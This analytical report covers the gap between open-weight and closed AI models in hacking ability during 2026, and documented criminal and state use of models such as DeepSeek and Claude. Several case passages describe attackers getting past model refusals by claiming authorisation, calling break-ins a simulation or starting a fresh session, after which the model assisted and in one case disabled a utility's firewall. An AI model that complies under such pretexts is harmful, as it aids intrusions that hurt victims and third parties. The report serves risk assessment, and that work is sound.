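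This explains much of the disagreement over GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model whose weights came out in late August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about four months behind, while the research group Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Those two closed models were six to seven months old when Epoch made the comparison in October, but only about four to six months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

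Testers also have to decide which closed models count. Raschka leaves out private models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Counting from the day a laboratory first had a model with a given ability would make every lag longer, but the extra time helps defenders only if the laboratory lets them use the model or at least warns them.

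Finally, nobody can measure the lag for a task that no open model can do yet. If a closed model first did it five months ago, a tester can say only that the lag is at least five months.

### The summer tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation, which put the lag at four to seven months, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

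The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so AISI's overall range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek.

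AISI gives more weight to the short tasks, because it has many of them and only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on a network lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at sticking to a long plan. Both models' lags on the short tasks were shorter than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025, but neither model's lag on the network was clearly shorter.

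CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on its short tasks. CAISI combined several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability, so the model was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking. Epoch AI has found the opposite pattern, with open models an average of four months behind in general ability since January and further behind in hacking.

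Kimi K3 shows how a general score can mislead. By Raschka's method, it was only 95 days behind in general ability. A week after Moonshot announced it in July, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

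The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model gets credit for each milestone it reaches on the way to a working attack. The best American models scored 76 per cent and Kimi K3 32 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models reached the last milestone, a full exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

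But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. No publicly released model had done so before April, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, so open models trailed by at most about four months in completing it once. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten attempts, which no open model had matched as of July. The lag in completing it reliably was therefore longer, by an unknown amount.

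### What a run costs

An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker if it is cheap enough to run many times. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

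For the price of one run with Opus, someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through a network, 71 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that can't manage a certain step will usually fail at it every time. AISI's networks also carry no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a well-run network the first few failures might get the attacker noticed and shut out.

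### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 at building full exploits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that when Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 410 attempts on ExploitBench, it built 50 full exploits, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be luck. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. An open model had come close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it.

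Anthropic sells closed models and has something to gain from alarming results about open ones, but government testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most capable open model for hacking so far, though still about four months behind closed models (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, The Straits Times). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 日本時事新聞, 2026). Epoch AI had it build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each (Lee, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

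By August, Mythos Preview was no longer at the frontier, so an open model close to it could still be far behind the best closed ones. The best American models had already built full exploits on about half of the ExploitBench tasks in July, although a different team ran that test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it wrote a new version of the test with 20 newer flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

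The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depend on one another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not all the same. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. That suggests a longer lag than CAISI found, though Irregular doesn't say that GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are equally good.

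The table lists the main published estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises one of them, which Lyptus Research published earlier in the year.

| Tester | Open model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
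| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Not named | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |

### Tests on which open models nearly win, or do win

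Two tests from November make the lag look much smaller. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks and compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek met 73 per cent of the objectives and the OpenAI model 81 per cent. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where a model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, with DeepSeek meeting 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model 27.

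In the other test, the Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several specially built web applications and had two open and five closed models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, did best, finding 93 per cent of the flaws in every run at 81 cents per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3, the other open model, found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Of the closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash equalled GLM-5.3's 86 per cent and the others did worse.

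DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which won A Security's test, scored zero on Anthropic's harder one. The two results are compatible, because a test can't show how much better the best model is if most models can find most of the flaws. A Security's test had only 14 flaws, so scores of 93 and 86 per cent differ by a single flaw. It also didn't include the strongest closed models available. The most expensive one it tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which GPT-6 Astra had by then overtaken.

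The easier tests may be the better guide to ordinary crime, because criminals can choose badly defended victims. An open model that finds simple flaws for less than a dollar each may be more useful to them than a better model that costs thirty times as much. The harder tests are more informative about tail risk, since an attack on a well-protected power grid or payment system probably takes skills that few models have. Open models were further behind on those skills, at least until GLM-5.3.

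Even a well-designed test can give the wrong lag for less obvious reasons.

- A model may remember the answer. When Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that it had planted in open-source programs, code that the model remembered from training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Closed models do this too.
- Developers may train on public tests, or on tasks very like them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it adds that the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look too large.
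- Models do better when they are allowed to work for longer. Lyptus measures the length of task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3-Codex this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process five times as much text.
- Testers use the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. On a general index, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

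AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of them. A criminal group that spent weeks on one model might get better results from it than AISI did.

### A steady lag is not smooth progress

If open models trail closed ones by a constant few months, they repeat every jump in ability, so the length of the lag doesn't show how suddenly abilities arrive. Suppose the best closed model scores 10 in January, 11 in February, 12 in March and 40 in April, and the best open model gets the same scores exactly five months later. The best open score then jumps from 12 to 40 between August and September.

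In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. At that point, Kimi K3 could not build a single full exploit on ExploitBench. The next month, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which later built dozens of full exploits.

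The step between the two models may be smaller than it looks, because different teams ran those two tests with different set-ups. But it is unlikely to be luck. If Kimi K3 had been as good as GLM-5.3 was when Anthropic tested it, the chance of Kimi K3 failing all 41 tasks would have been at most about 1 in 200. Anthropic also ran both models on its harder test, where Kimi K3 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent. Those two scores come from the same team, but the step between them is smaller than the ExploitBench results suggest.

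Progress looks more gradual when a test gives credit for partial success. On ExploitBench's milestones, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in June and Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in July. Neither model built a full exploit, so a count of full exploits alone would not have shown that open models were getting closer. An exploit is useless until every part of it works, so a model can improve for months without becoming dangerous in this way and then need only a small further improvement to become so.

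The jump also came quickly, with Z.ai announcing GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. (eWeek puts the base model at 700 billion parameters, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion, so the cost of running it is uncertain.) If a developer can add this much ability to a finished model, somebody else who downloads its weights and has enough computing power might be able to do the same, without waiting for a new release.

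The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so they could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that in April, AISI found that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. At that rate, a lag of 5.7 months means closed models can complete tasks 2.7 times as long as open models can.

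Open models could fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. In 2025, the midpoint of AISI's range for the lag was eight months. If abilities were doubling every eight months, closed models were ahead by a factor of 2. In July 2026, the midpoint was 5.5 months. If abilities were then doubling every four months, closed models were ahead by a factor of about 2.6. This comparison is rough because the two sets of measurements don't fit together perfectly.

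People who follow closed models get some notice of a jump in what open models can do. Anyone who read about Mythos Preview in April could have guessed that an open model would eventually do the same things. This warning differs from the one Alexander relies on, because it comes from test results that most voters and politicians never see.

### The hardened network

By December the best closed models were far better at hacking than Mythos Preview. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a new simulated network with the security measures of a careful company and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had got through.

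GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that an equipment fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

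The result also shows that progress at the frontier can be sudden. The success rate rose from 0% with one OpenAI model to 100% with a later one. Five months before GPT-6 Astra came out, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, a much easier network. AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but the models still improved faster than it expected.

However, the test was easier than AISI intended, because the set-up mistakenly gave the models extra access to the internal systems at the start, though no passwords. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff or AI system was monitoring it or responding to the attack. It was small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*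 reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model's attacks on fully hardened targets failed. Many organisations' systems are far from fully hardened. The NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

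GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model with similar hacking ability will arrive between January and April 2027. An open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which existed by 1 December, would follow by the start of July. The NCSC uses a lag of four to six months and also expects open models to reach this level during 2027. These open models would probably be cheap to use. In Vals's tests, DeepSeek cost roughly a tenth as much to run as an OpenAI model. If the same ratio held between GPT-6.2 Astra and its open equivalent, a median run on Zero Energy would cost about $17 with the open model.

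These dates are extrapolated from a trend based on a handful of open models. GLM-5.3 is the only clear case of an open model repeating a large jump in hacking ability, and nobody knows whether the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is as easy to repeat.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chinese developers can catch up partly by distilling stronger closed models. The Decoder suggests that reliance on distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building exploits. This is plausible, because the public versions of closed models refuse much of this work, so a model trained on their answers will learn a lot about programming and less about attacks. If so, keeping the strongest hacking models from the public also keeps them from being copied, and a crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag.

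GLM-5.3 is evidence against relying on a ban on distillation. Axios reported in August that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A model that practises on tasks with a clear result, such as whether an attack works, can improve without a stronger model to copy. A ban might slow such a developer down, but the developer could still train models this way.

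Practice takes a lot of computing power. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a frontier model requires. Lambert made much the same argument in the spring, when he doubted that an open model comparable to Mythos would appear in 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out a few months later. The shortage of chips has not stopped the lag from shrinking so far, but it may matter more in future if each new step in hacking takes much more practice than the last.

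Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in general ability, but that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is more a reason to distrust the trend lines than a forecast, because developers that learn partly by copying closed models will find it harder to improve once they have nothing better to copy. However, a voluntary slowdown by closed developers, which Amodei has called for, would shorten the lag whatever the open developers did.

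The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, no open model that Anthropic tested would have scored above zero on its harder test in September. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest models for hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. The delay was only two weeks, but Z.ai might wait longer with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

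A company that keeps a strong model closed lengthens the lag only until another company publishes one as good. Suppose five developers can each build such a model, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it closed. If they decide independently, the chance that all five models stay closed is only 33 per cent. The decisions may not be independent, because a government could order all the developers in its country to hold back, or one developer's caution could persuade the others. But more companies are becoming able to publish strong models, now including Amazon with Ergo.

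## What attackers have done with open models so far

By December 2026, security firms had documented enough AI-assisted attacks to give some idea of who uses open models to do harm and how soon they start. The best evidence about open models concerns hackers linked to China, who favour DeepSeek. Ransomware gangs, which lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand money, seem to have relied mostly on closed models. Ransomware reached record levels in the autumn, but it had been rising for almost a year before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

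### Chinese hackers and DeepSeek

In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the groups used DeepSeek and other open models at several stages of an attack. One group wrote exploits with DeepSeek, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek.

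TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from these operations, which are good evidence that the hackers used AI, although the firm couldn't always tell which model. The doubling is less certain because TeamT5's published remarks don't give the number of attacks or the dates it compared. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from other possible changes, such as the groups hiring more people or receiving orders to spy more. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the number of attacks, not the damage each one did.

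TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers in China choose DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards, while Western models take much more effort to trick. Researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot had published the model only weeks earlier, but the lack of incidents fits Lambert's view that hardware costs hold attackers back. It also suggests that a cheap, older model can do more damage in practice than the best open one.

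A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai tried to automate whole attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands by itself. In a session on 7 May, DeepSeek tried to exploit a known flaw in one program, found that the only vulnerable target lacked the settings the attack needed, and looked for a more promising flaw. It chose one in n8n, a workflow tool with about 647,000 copies online, and found three vulnerable copies in China but couldn't break into any of them.

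Every attack that DeepSeek ran by itself failed. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but did so by hand. Unit 42 thinks the automatic attacks would have worked if the targets' settings had been slightly weaker. The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's online service, so the company could have noticed the attacks and closed the account, as the developer of a closed model could. The hacker benefited from the model's weak safeguards but didn't need its published weights.

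The most damaging of these automated attacks hit the Taiwanese government in July. Over about four days, a system running up to eight AI agents at once stole more than 2,500 personnel records. People had built the system and chosen the targets. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. The agents got into 85 employees' accounts by guessing passwords that followed a pattern based on employee numbers. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes the techniques as familiar and only the speed and independence of the agents as new.

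CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to open-source AI models. But the two components it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are programs for running agents, and both can work with closed models. The attackers also had to tell the model that they were running an authorised test before it would help. They would have had little need to do this with an open model whose refusals had been removed, so they were probably using either a closed model or an open one with its safeguards intact.

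### Ransomware gangs and Claude

The best-documented ransomware case involves a Russian-speaking gang called Aur0ra, which left one of its servers open to the internet. Satter (2026) reports in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* that the security firm Gambit found 28 conversations on that server between the hackers and an agent in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was more than six months old when the conversations began in April. The hackers told the agent that the break-ins were a simulation. Gambit's head of threat intelligence guessed that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50 per cent faster.

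Sophos, another security company, recovered more of the gang's files in August. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes agents that mapped networks, searched for passwords and in some cases gained administrator access. Three of the companies where agents gained this access later appeared on the gang's leak site, where it names its victims. People still made the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware. The gang used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added models from xAI and Moonshot. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, but the gang apparently used them through Cursor rather than running them itself.

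A suspected member of another ransomware operation, The Gentlemen, used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 against six organisations in late June. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports that Claude refused to continue one break-in because the system was live and permission to touch it was unconfirmed. The hacker opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude helped. At an Australian energy utility, Claude uploaded an edited firewall configuration and the firewall became unreachable. An attacker who only wants money can therefore cut off part of a utility by accident, and an error-prone agent makes this more likely.

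Other cases were less impressive than they first sounded. In July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it called the first ransomware attack run entirely by a language model. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel replied in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person was still directing the model and seemed unskilled. The attacker had stored no keys for unlocking the data and given no bitcoin address, so a victim could not have paid. Two weeks later Sysdig reported that the same attacker was using ransomware built to destroy trained AI models, which are much harder to replace than ordinary files.

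### What investigators can see

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that OpenAI caught using ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise found through its own monitoring that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against 30 organisations in September 2025. The developer of an open model cannot monitor people who run it privately.

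This difference could badly distort the count. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones, and investigators discover one in ten of the first group but only one in 100 of the second. They would document 100 cases with closed models and ten with open ones. Closed models would account for 91 per cent of known cases even though equal numbers of criminals used each kind.

Evidence from attackers' own files is less biased because it doesn't depend on a developer's monitoring. The table shows how the main cases were discovered.

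| Attackers | Model | How investigators know |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked groups | Mostly DeepSeek (open), sometimes Claude (closed) | Attackers' scripts and logs |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek (open, but on its developer's servers) | The agent accidentally put the hacker's files online |
| Attackers of the Taiwanese government | Unnamed, reportedly open | An online archive of the attackers' files |
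| Aur0ra | Mostly Claude (closed), later also a Moonshot model (open) | An exposed server and recovered files |
| Suspected member of The Gentlemen | Claude (closed) | Gambit's investigation of the break-ins |
| Hackers of 30 organisations in 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's own monitoring |

Excluding the last row, Chinese hackers mostly used DeepSeek and ransomware gangs mostly used Claude. RUSI's judgement therefore probably reflects a real preference for closed models among the gangs, and not only who is looking for attacks. But there are only a handful of cases, and nearly all involve attackers who left their files where strangers could find them, so the table would miss a careful criminal who ran an open model offline.

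The trade in stolen accounts also suggests that criminals prefer AI services to open models they run themselves. InfoCom's *Νέα έκθεση της Check Point Research για τον τριπλό ρόλο του AI* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, found criminal forums increasingly interested in lasting access to AI services and reliable ways around their safeguards. In one operation, thieves collected nearly 3,000 keys and logins for AI accounts in seven weeks. Stolen access also leaves someone else to be billed and suspected, but criminals would have less reason to steal it if they thought an open model on their own hardware was just as good.

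About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). But he said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good, and that criminals mostly lacked the skill to use AI on a huge scale.

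In early 2026 IBM found one such program, which it named Slopoly. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* calls AI-written malware "relatively unspectacular". The researchers couldn't identify the model that wrote it but guessed from the code's quality that it was a weaker one. Even so, the program kept a ransomware gang connected to a victim's server for more than a week. Criminals thus take an interest in a new model within days. They seem to need longer to use it competently, but they can do damage before then.

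The cases with closed models also indicate what people could do with open ones. Uren describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let Claude work out the details. He thinks the hacker could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. If he is right, gangs that keep using Claude do so out of habit or convenience, and could switch if Anthropic became better at catching them.

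### Ransomware before and after GLM-5.3

Z.ai wrote on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. If criminals had quickly put that ability to use, the effect might appear in ransomware figures. Three firms count the victims that gangs claim on their leak sites.

| Claimed victims in 2026 | July | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
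| Check Point | 964 | 1,042 | 824 | 1,063 | – |
| NCC Group | 973 | 1,073 | 851 | 1,049 | – |
| Comparitech | – | – | 823 | 1,040 | 1,122 |

September was the first full month in which anyone could download GLM-5.3. Check Point's ransomware count fell by a fifth that month, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). In October it rose to a monthly record, slightly above August's level, according to @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026). NCC Group's figures followed a very similar pattern, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026) and Excélsior's *Octubre dispara 23% los ciberataques de ransomware* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reports that Comparitech recorded its highest monthly count in November.

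The figures therefore show a gradual rise in victims but no clear jump, and the rise began before GLM-5.3. The security firm Black Kite found 60 per cent more victims between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Its total of 7,551 across both periods implies a rise from about 480 to 770 victims a month. Some later annual comparisons overstate recent growth because they start before this rise. Nord Security's count for July to September was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, but only 8.6 per cent higher than in the previous three months. Comparitech puts the quarterly increase at 27 per cent, so the firms disagree about how fast the number of victims rose.

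Security firms also disagree about why ransomware attacks have risen. NCC Group called October's rise a likely early sign that attackers now find and exploit flaws faster, and linked it to AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026). Nord Security gives more ordinary explanations in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Police action had held the numbers down in 2025. The Gentlemen is competing with an older gang, Qilin, for hackers and victims, and offers its hackers 90 per cent of each ransom instead of the usual 70 to 80. Many gangs now steal data without locking it up, which is quicker and lets them attack more organisations. They still get in through weak passwords and unpatched software.

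Counts of claimed victims are a poor measure of ransomware. Victims had confirmed only 74 of November's 1,122 attacks when Comparitech published its figures. In July, one gang listed a batch of apparently old cases as new. Gangs also mostly name victims who haven't paid, so the count can rise simply because fewer victims pay. This effect is probably small, since if the share who pay fell from 28 to 24 per cent, the number who don't would rise by only about 6 per cent. But the counts can swing by a fifth from month to month, so an open model could have added 5 or 10 per cent to ransomware without anyone being able to tell.

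Nothing in the accounts cited here connects the ransomware gang n0n to GLM-5.3, though the timing could suggest a link. Researchers first noticed the gang on 18 September, about three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and by November it was claiming more victims than any other gang. It appears to use AI agents heavily, but Check Point says it uses commercial AI platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Emerging Ransomware Gang Uses Backup Destruction Threats* reports that it gets in with stolen passwords.

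In November n0n also claimed to have stolen data from two card companies and a large bank. The bank denied the theft and blamed a recent outage on a software bug, according to National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents*. Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator had outages that month too. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

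Ransom payments give a rough idea of losses, though they leave out repairs and lost business. Help Net Security reports that the average payment fell by 45 per cent in a quarter, to just over $1 million, while the median rose by 167 per cent, to $400,000. So the typical payment grew, while the largest ones shrank or became rarer. The number of exploited flaws hasn't clearly jumped either, at least at the Glasswing firms, which Mosk followed until September.

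Some individual attacks did a lot of damage. Excélsior's list for the autumn includes the theft of about 100 million euros from a French bank and an attack on the refrigeration systems of French shops. The refrigeration attack affected around 700 shops, spoiled food and led to about 20 fires. French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but that doesn't establish whether the attackers used an AI model.

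### Terrorists

Terrorists have used AI too, but the clearest public case involves a closed model. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the charge sheet. This evidence comes from a criminal investigation rather than OpenAI's monitoring, but it is also biased, because police investigate only the plots they discover, and a company's records can help them discover one.

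CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are short of money and skilled people, and a failed experiment can expose the whole group, so they prefer weapons they know will work. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics or makes a practical mistake, which a chatbot can't prevent. CSIS therefore predicts that AI will modestly improve the abilities of the least skilled attackers, and will help more with propaganda, recruitment and fraud than with spectacular attacks.

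A group too cautious to use an untested weapon still risks little by asking a model how to make a familiar one more reliable. With an open model, it also avoids the risk of a company reading the question. CSIS counted almost 369,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in May 2026, any of which a group could download and adapt.

The prediction that AI's effect will be cumulative is about most attacks, and it may not hold for rare, severe ones. If AI makes a hundred would-be bombers slightly more competent and one small group much more dangerous, the trend will look gradual until that group succeeds.

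### What three quiet months can rule out

GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 100 days by early December, and nobody had traced a disaster to them. If an open model caused a disaster once a year on average, there would still be a 76 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 days. If the chance of a disaster were one in ten each year, that would rise to 97 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, 100 days without a disaster rules out only rates of about 11 or more a year.

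The record for those months is also incomplete. The attacks on Taiwan's government became public about six weeks after they began, the Zhuhai hacker's session after 12 weeks and Aur0ra's conversations after 20. Misuse of GLM-5.3 in October could easily stay hidden until 2027. A large, destructive attack would be obvious at once, but investigators might need months to learn which model the attackers had used, or might never find out.

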